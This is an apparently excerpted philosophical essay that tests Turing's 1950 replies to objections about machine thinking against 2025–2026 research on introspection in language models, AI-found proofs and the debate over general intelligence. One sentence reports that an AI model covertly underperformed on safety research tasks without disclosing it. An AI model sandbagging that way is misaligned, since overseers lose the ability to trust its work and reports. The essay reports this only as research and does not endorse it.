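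Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised a related worry in 1956. A machine could in principle pass the test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table of possible conversations, and it would presumably not be thinking. Copeland answers that no such table could exist in the real world, and that Turing needed his test to be reliable only in the real world. This is a good defence of the test as practical evidence, though it implies that how a machine produces its answers matters.

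### Sorting the modern objections

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sorted fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines by level and by force. The level is where the obstacle lies, whether in the outputs a system gives for its inputs, the method it uses to get them, or its physical make-up. The force has three degrees. Under an objection of degree 1, consciousness depends on something other than computation, which a digital machine might still have. Under one of degree 2, the right organisation is very hard to achieve in a digital machine, and under one of degree 3 it is impossible.

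Only three of the fourteen objections, including the argument from Gödel's theorem, concern inputs and outputs. A person who holds any of the other eleven can accept that a machine might answer every question as a human would. For example, integrated information theory measures consciousness by how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. A system whose signals travel in only one direction scores zero, yet it can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs. If the theory is right, a machine could play the imitation game perfectly and have no consciousness at all.

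Campero and colleagues disagree among themselves about which objections succeed, and they leave the Chinese Room unsorted because it is unclear whether it targets the rule-following programs of Searle's time or all computation. Jefferson's statement that "no mechanism could feel" is of degree 3, but he gave no reason that would assign it to a level. This is a serious gap because a brain is also a physical mechanism in some sense, so Jefferson needed to say what brains have that machines must lack.

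### Can a model recognise its own words?

Researchers have begun to test something close to Jefferson's demand that the machine know it wrote the sonnet. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reported experiments on Claude, the family of LLMs made by his employer, Anthropic, which first published the work in October 2025. What a model says about its inner states is weak evidence, since it was trained on many human descriptions of inner states. Lindsey therefore altered the states directly and checked whether the model's reports changed to match.

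He first recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer of the network, as it prepared to talk about a word such as "bread". He subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread, and then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. In one experiment he told the model that he might inject a "thought" in this way, and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

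The experiment closest to Jefferson's demand uses a feature called prefilling, which lets someone else write part of the model's reply. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he repeated the test, he injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activity from before the prefilled answer. Claude then accepted the word as its own more often, and invented a reason for having thought of it.

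Lindsey ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. Injecting the pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced answer. So the model's verdict depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, not just on rereading the conversation and judging whether "bread" was a likely reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of longer passages, found that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35 per cent of inserted text that opposed its preferences and never disowned text it had written itself.

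A model that Lindsey can trick into claiming someone else's word cannot reliably identify what it wrote. But people make similar mistakes. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. The volunteers noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and often explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

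Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models recognize their own writing without saying so. They measured a model's uncertainty about the next word by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible word. Entropy is zero when the model is certain. Five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was least uncertain when reading its own. A version of Llama without the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot showed no such difference. Models could also report when someone had prefilled their reply, but through a different mechanism that became active only just before they had to answer the question. "Knowing that it had written it" may therefore be at least two separate abilities in a machine.

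Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) challenge the injected-thought experiment in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They argue that a model might report an injection because it detects something unusual, without being aware of its own states in particular. They added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

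Other work supports part of this criticism. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect an injection without being able to say what it was, and tend to guess common, concrete words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests improves detection by about 50 per cent, so the usual scores may understate what models can detect. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. Their criticism also applies less easily to the forced-word experiment, where the model accepted the forced word only when the injected concept matched it. A general sense that something was wrong would not explain that result.

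These experiments suggest that some models have a limited and unreliable ability to keep track of what they intended to say. They have no bearing on Jefferson's demand that a machine have feelings, and Lindsey does not claim otherwise.

### Objection 5: "you will never be able to make one do X"

Some people accept what machines have done so far but insist that no machine will ever do some further thing, X. Turing collected examples of X. Some are traits, such as being kind, friendly, resourceful or beautiful, and having initiative or a sense of humour. Others are abilities: to use words properly, learn from experience, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, think about oneself, behave as variously as a man or do something really new. The list also includes falling in love, making someone else fall in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

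People rarely argue for these claims, which Turing thought came from their experience with existing machines. A person sees thousands of machines, all ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

This diagnosis, like the one about wounded pride, does not refute the belief. But Turing also had reason to think the sample misleading, because a universal machine, unlike a typewriter or a lathe, can do the work of any discrete-state machine. He overstated his case when he said the complaint about lack of variety just means that machines have little storage. Varied behaviour requires storage, but a large store full of random digits does nothing interesting.

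Turing discussed mistakes more carefully. Critics said that an interrogator could identify the machine because it would never get a sum wrong, and he replied that a machine programmed for the game would make errors on purpose. He then distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion, which people confuse. An error of functioning is a breakdown, such as a faulty valve, that makes a machine behave differently from how its designer intended. An error of conclusion is a false statement from a machine that is working as built. Philosophers who say that machines cannot make mistakes are thinking of abstract machines, which by definition never break down. Such a machine can still make errors of conclusion. It might type "0 = 1" repeatedly, or draw a false conclusion from good evidence by a method that is usually reliable.

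Melanie Mitchell notes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that a system that accurately summarises real books may also write confident summaries of books that do not exist. Such summaries are normally errors of conclusion, because the hardware has done every calculation correctly.

The distinction is less clear for LLMs than it was for Turing's machines. Nobody wrote the rule that produced the false summary, and the developers did not want that result, so it is unclear what "working as built" means for a system shaped by training. The mistakes can also look inhuman. Mitchell adds that a model may answer a question perfectly and then struggle when it is reworded. Turing had expected the kind of mistake a machine made to reveal it as a machine, though he blamed mechanical faults.

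Research from 2025 bears on three more things Turing listed as supposedly beyond machines: telling right from wrong, learning from experience, and making someone fall in love with them. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare moral advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*'s ethics column. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to LLMs and to people, and varied the wording of the questions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to reason by rewarding it for correct final answers, much as Turing proposed to teach machines by reward and punishment. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed 1,506 popular posts from an online forum for people with AI partners.

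| Supposed disability | Evidence | What a critic could still demand |
|---|---|---|
| Make mistakes | Models write confident summaries of books that do not exist (Mitchell) | Mistakes of the kind people make |
| Tell right from wrong | People rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral and trustworthy than the columnist's (Dillion), but most models leaned towards "no" however the question was put (Cheung) | Consistent judgement, and caring about what is right |
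| Learn from experience | Score on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16 to over 70 per cent during training (DeepSeek) | Lasting learning after training ends |
| Make someone fall in love with it | Members described relationships that often began by accident, and some wore wedding rings (Pataranutaporn) | Nothing, since only the person has to feel love |
| Be the subject of its own thought | Claude Opus 4.1 identified about 20 per cent of injected concepts (Lindsey) | Reliable self-knowledge, and awareness that it feels |

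Turing set a low standard for a machine being the subject of its own thought. He argued that the subject matter of a machine solving an equation is the equation, so a machine that helps write its own program, or predicts the effect of changes to itself, is its own subject matter. Lindsey's experiments test a more demanding kind of self-reference, because the model has to report on its current state.

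Turing suspected that many of these complaints are the argument from consciousness in disguise. If someone shows that a machine can do X and explains how, the critic is unimpressed because the method, being mechanical, seems "really rather base". The right-hand column shows where this happens. For example, a later model may satisfy a critic who asks for consistent moral judgement, since that only requires better performance. But if the critic adds that the machine must care about what is right, the critic has returned to Jefferson's demand for feeling, which no improvement in performance will meet. A critic can honestly make this demand, since telling right from wrong may well involve caring, but should state it at the start.

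### The dispute in *Nature*

In their *Nature* comment of February 2026, Chen and colleagues answer ten objections to the claim that LLMs already have general intelligence, and say that several of these echo the objections Turing answered. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, says they use three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: conversation good enough for a Turing test; expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems; and revolutionary discovery. They argue that LLMs have reached the first two tiers and that few humans ever reach the third.

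They answer the objection that LLMs have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without anyone thinking him less intelligent for it. They answer the objection that LLMs state falsehoods by saying that people have false memories and biases too. Critics now cite mistakes as proof that machines are not intelligent, whereas the critics Turing answered in 1950 expected a machine to be recognisable because it never made any.

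Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of responding to each success by predicting that machines will fail at something just beyond it. The accusation applies to critics who stop counting an ability as thinking once a machine acquires it, but not to those whose standard has stayed the same.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus say that the other side has changed its standard. They point to a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and complain that enthusiasts have replaced it with high scores on benchmarks. This is a fair answer to the charge of retreating, although the definition makes intelligence a matter of degree and sets no threshold. Some of their examples have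 dated badly. They discounted AI's mathematical proofs as solutions to isolated and sometimes obscure problems, but by the end of 2026 AI had proved far more important results.

Their better argument is that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In one comparison, LLMs often gave news outlets the same reliability ratings as human judges did, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people withheld judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings. Matching answers can therefore be misleading. But the researchers discovered the difference by looking at more behaviour, in harder cases, which was the purpose of Turing's oral examination. The result is a reason to examine machines' behaviour more thoroughly rather than to stop judging them by it.

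In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and LLMs by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. People are the original examples of intelligence, and nobody fully understands how their minds work. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci holds that this principle is enough to explain what LLMs do, so there is no need to suppose that they understand anything. On this view, establishing that a machine has general intelligence would require showing behaviour that its known mechanism cannot fully explain.

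No machine could meet that standard, because everything a machine does has an explanation in its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain as completely, the same reasoning would imply that people had never been intelligent. Next-word prediction describes what the training of LLMs rewards, not the procedures they have learned for predicting words. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment (and is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests), says in Johnson's account that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Vannacci never has to retreat when a machine succeeds, but only because no success would count as evidence of intelligence. Turing described this attitude in 1950, when he wrote that critics think a method base simply because it is mechanical.

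## Originality and behaviour without rules

Turing's list of supposed disabilities includes doing something really new, which he also treated as a separate objection (6). He took this objection from Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. A related objection, the argument from informality (8), is that machines follow rules and people do not. Both objections assume that a machine does only what someone has specified in advance.

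### Objection 6: what Lovelace wrote

The remark comes from Lovelace's Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full. She warns against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She writes that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate new truths. Libarynth's *the analytical engine* also includes the next sentences, where she says that the engine's purpose is to help people use what they already know. But she also expects an indirect benefit, because rearranging mathematics to suit the engine would show the subject in a new light. Elsewhere in the notes, she suggests that the engine might compose elaborate music.

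Lovelace was describing one design, and she gave no argument that every possible machine must share its limits. The physicist Douglas Hartree read her this way in a 1949 book, writing that her statement does not rule out electronic equipment that will "think for itself" or learn, though the machines of her time did not seem able to. Turing agreed fully. He later discussed the stronger claim that a machine can only do what people know how to order, and pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence lacks the word "only".

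Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, describes a dispute between Turing and Hartree that lasted from 1946 to 1951. Hartree valued computers for their speed of calculation, and he used Lovelace's notes to play down Turing's expectation that machines would outperform people intellectually.

### Turing's replies

Turing's argument from universality is neat but proves little. If some discrete-state machine can originate things, the Analytical Engine could in principle have mimicked it, because the Engine was universal. But the dispute is over whether any such machine can. The argument shows only that a critic cannot consistently credit newer digital machines with originality while denying it to Babbage's.

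Turing answered the claim that machines never do anything really new by arguing that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. This does not show that machines are original, but it rules out defining original work as work that owes nothing to what came before, since people's work would not meet that definition either.

Turing preferred to discuss whether a machine can take people by surprise, and said that machines often surprised him. He explained that he calculated hastily, assumed that two voltages were equal, and forgot the assumption by the end of the experiment. Such surprises show only that he made a mistake. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own, and answered that finding something surprising takes such an act whether the cause is a man, a book or a machine. This is true, but it is a reason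 not to use surprise as a test of originality.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci pressed the point in 2001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they called Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because a computer can do things that nobody intended without originating anything. They proposed a Lovelace Test instead. An artificial agent A, whose designer is H, passes if it meets three conditions:

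1. A produces some output, o.
2. A did not produce o through a fluke such as a hardware error, but through a process that it can repeat.
3. H, or anyone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o by appeal to A's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

The third condition makes originality depend on the designer's ignorance. A machine could stop being original because its designer came to understand it, even if nothing in the machine had changed. The condition is also either too easy or impossible to meet, depending on what counts as an explanation. If an explanation has to say in understandable terms why an LLM produced particular words, the developers can seldom give one, so even a dull sentence about the weather might pass. If a record of every calculation is enough, no digital machine will pass.

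The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people originate something in almost every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. The imitation game tests this ability. LLMs now meet this modest standard, but a critic who wants a higher one should specify it and check that ordinary people meet it.

Turing's best reply is that a mind which learns a fact does not see all its consequences at once, though he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially tempted to assume that it does. If it did, a machine that worked out consequences would contribute nothing. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine the best moves in every position, but a person who has learnt the rules still has to find those moves.

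### Teaching instead of programming

Lovelace's remark best fits a machine whose programmer writes out every step. Turing thought writing a program this way would be too slow. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need about fifty years to program a machine for the imitation game, if they discarded none of their work. He proposed instead writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

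Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. If a teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information conveyed could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so a child learning a poem this way would be punished many times. Turing concluded that the machine also needed "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language for giving it orders. Developers of LLMs similarly use text for most of the teaching and rewards to adjust the result.

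Turing also recommended some randomness, since learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The example favours the systematic method. Only 81 works, and counting up from 51 finds it on the thirty-first try, whereas random guessing with repeats takes 149 tries on average. Random search does better when many answers would work, and Turing believed this was true of teaching.

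Turing hoped for a "super-critical" machine. A neutron entering an atomic pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought that most human minds resemble the smaller pile and give back less than one idea for each they receive, while a few turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same. He admitted the analogy was not a convincing argument and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

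Education is a real answer to Lovelace's objection because the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what happens inside it. The teacher chooses the lessons but does not specify what the machine will do with them. Turing acknowledged that some of the machine's operating rules never change and that learning alters only lesser, temporary ones. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. A defender of Lovelace can therefore argue that everything the machine does still follows from rules that people wrote.

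Arthur Samuel, who wrote a draughts program at IBM that learned to play better than he did, took this position in 1960. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had warned in *Science* that machines can go beyond their designers' limitations. He feared that a machine too fast for people to supervise might pursue the purpose they had given it instead of what they wanted. Samuel replied in the same journal that machines have no will of their own. He argued that any intentions they seem to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer supplied.

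Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because a goal can follow from a programmer's instructions even if the programmer would have rejected it. Samuel's explanation of where a machine's behaviour comes from does not prevent the outcome Wiener feared. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model, without being told to, did worse work on some safety research and did not disclose it.

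### The mathematics of 2026

Lovelace's most specific claim was that the engine could not anticipate mathematical truths. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a good test of whether this still holds for machines. It implies that the number of primes up to n differs by not much more than √n from the number expected if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln x chance of being prime.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had produced with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics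 library, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

These checks cannot establish how much of the proof was Claude's work. The best evidence is Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a suitable version of the real problem. Sergei Stepanov's earlier proof of a related theorem relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an equation has the same root. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge's work with Claude led to a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates some multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge says that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

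Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have found the proof alone, because it needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician as well as Lean and Mathlib, which contains over two million lines that people wrote over many years. This is a fair correction to the idea that someone just asked Claude for a proof. It also fits Lovelace's prediction of an indirect benefit, since people first had to rearrange mathematics to suit the machine. But Marcus adds that he has heard of no new techniques or concepts, which is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's description. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and so is not neutral, but he named a specific step that other mathematicians can look for in the code.

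Other results needed much less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October release of more than 370 results, most of which came from a single prompt. The release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She thought the paper was horribly written but said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones she knew.

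Anthropic reports that Claude found a mathematical result nobody had asked for. In August, Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but it found something else about the zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis, as an "unintended byproduct".

Later results from OpenAI include a construction and a faster method. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The faster method computes the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. The usual fast method takes about n log n steps for n data points. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), OpenAI proved that about n√(log n)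 steps are enough, and that no method of the standard kind can use fewer. For a billion points, log n is about 30 and its square root is about 5.5.

Lovelace's claim is therefore false of present machines. People asked for most of these results, but she wrote of what "we know how to order", and nobody knew how to order the steps of these proofs. The results also support Turing's point about consequences, because each proof follows from principles that mathematicians already accepted, but finding it was still an achievement.

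### Parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues raised an objection related to Lovelace's. They argued that a language model strings words together according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. Turing had also used the image of a parrot in 1950, when he wrote that an oral examination exposes learning "parrot fashion".

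In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues took the objection to mean that LLMs only recombine what they have seen and so must fail at anything new. They replied that LLMs solve unpublished mathematical problems, and that training on computer code improves their reasoning in other fields. They added that human intelligence might itself be a sophisticated kind of parroting.

The results from later in 2026 settle the question of new problems in their favour. A critic can still call the proofs recombinations, but every proof a person has written is one too. The results are weaker evidence about meaning, because a Lean proof is correct whether or not anyone understands it. Aaronson (2026) used "stochastic parrots" ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, though many readers missed the irony. He expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they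 can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

Turing's oral examination would be better evidence of understanding than the proof itself. An examiner could ask a model why a step works, or what would happen if one assumption changed. Moshkovitz tried something like this with the unique games paper. When she asked Astra to state the properties of one component, it gave a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper.

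### Objection 8: rules and laws

The argument from informality holds that people are not machines because nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation. Turing accepted the premise. Drivers, for example, stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may show both together. Stopping seems safest, yet it may lead to a further difficulty that the rules do not cover. Turing called rules like these "rules of conduct", meaning rules that a person can know and act on.

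Let R mean that a person has a complete set of rules of conduct, L that complete laws of nature govern the person's behaviour, and M that the person is a machine.

| | The objection | Turing's repair |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | If R, then M | If M, then L |
| Second premise | Not R | Not L |
| Conclusion | Not M | Not M |
| Problem | The conclusion does not follow | Nobody can establish "not L" |

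The fallacy in this objection is denying the antecedent. The objection has the same form as the argument that all dogs are mammals, a cat is not a dog, and so a cat is not a mammal. Turing called the fallacy glaring but misidentified it as an undistributed middle, which is the mistake of concluding that cats are dogs because both are mammals.

Turing repaired the argument by replacing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". He held that anything with complete laws of this kind is some sort of machine, and that any such machine has them. The repaired argument is valid, but no one can establish its second premise, that people have no complete laws of behaviour. Only observation can find such laws, and no amount of unsuccessful searching would justify concluding that there are none.

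An appeal to chance does not support the objection either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the world is deterministic, laws fix what both people and machines do. If it is not, a digital machine can take input from a random physical process and become unpredictable too.

### A program that defied prediction

Turing supported his point with a small program on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Although laws completely determined the program's behaviour, he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number. At one reply every two seconds, an observer would see about 16 billion replies in a thousand years, the period Turing mentioned. That is fewer than two for every million possible inputs, so the observer would have to work out the program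 rather than compile a list of its replies.

Turing did not prove that this challenge was unbeatable, and a modern codebreaker might have beaten it. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali supplied the missing theory in *How to Construct Random Functions*, which defined a pseudorandom function as one that is quick to compute with a secret key but looks random without it. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs on chosen inputs from those of a truly random function with more than a negligible advantage. Anyone who could predict its output for an untried input could tell the two functions apart, because nobody can predict the output of a truly random function.

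Their construction uses a generator that turns one random-looking number into two. The program starts with the key as its current number and reads the input one binary digit at a time. At each digit it applies the generator to the current number, then keeps the first result for a 0 or the second for a 1. The last number it keeps is the reply. Suitable generators exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. On that assumption, a short program can obey exact laws that no observer could discover from its behaviour in a reasonable time.

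### Dreyfus, and machines without written rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a stronger case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He accepted that physical laws govern the human body but argued that they are no use to a programmer, who needs rules for dealing with meaningful situations, not the motion of particles. He argued that everyday skill does not consist of such rules. A rule holds only in normal circumstances, and recognising those would take further rules with exceptions of their own. In his view, people avoid this regress because they already have a sense of what matters, which comes from having bodies, needs and a shared way of life.

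Turing's reply does not answer Dreyfus, since laws of behaviour can exist without anyone being able to turn them into a program. Dreyfus's criticism was powerful against the AI of his time, when programmers tried to write down knowledge as explicit facts and rules. Neural networks avoid much of this criticism. Nobody writes rules for how an LLM recognises a joke. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers until the answers improve. The network still runs on exact arithmetic, which in Turing's terms is a law of behaviour rather than a rule of conduct.

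Dreyfus was right that written rules would not be enough, but his argument does not show that a digital machine cannot acquire the skill in another way. He later viewed neural networks more favourably, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. Models that learned to converse mainly from text are strong evidence against this doubt about language, but much weaker evidence about physical skills or whether anything matters to a machine.

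Developers have faced Turing's traffic-light problem. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Explanations can help in cases that no rule covers, but rules are easier to check, and the constitution keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The objection from informality depends on the premise that every machine has complete rules of conduct, and Claude is a machine without them.

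Claude does have complete laws of behaviour, apart from the random choices in its output, and Anthropic's researchers can inspect and alter every number in the network. Even so, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team is turning from full explanation towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text, though it does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. These researchers have more access than the observers of Turing's program, who saw only its replies. If they still cannot fully explain how the model works, the lack of a similar explanation for people is no evidence that people are not machines.
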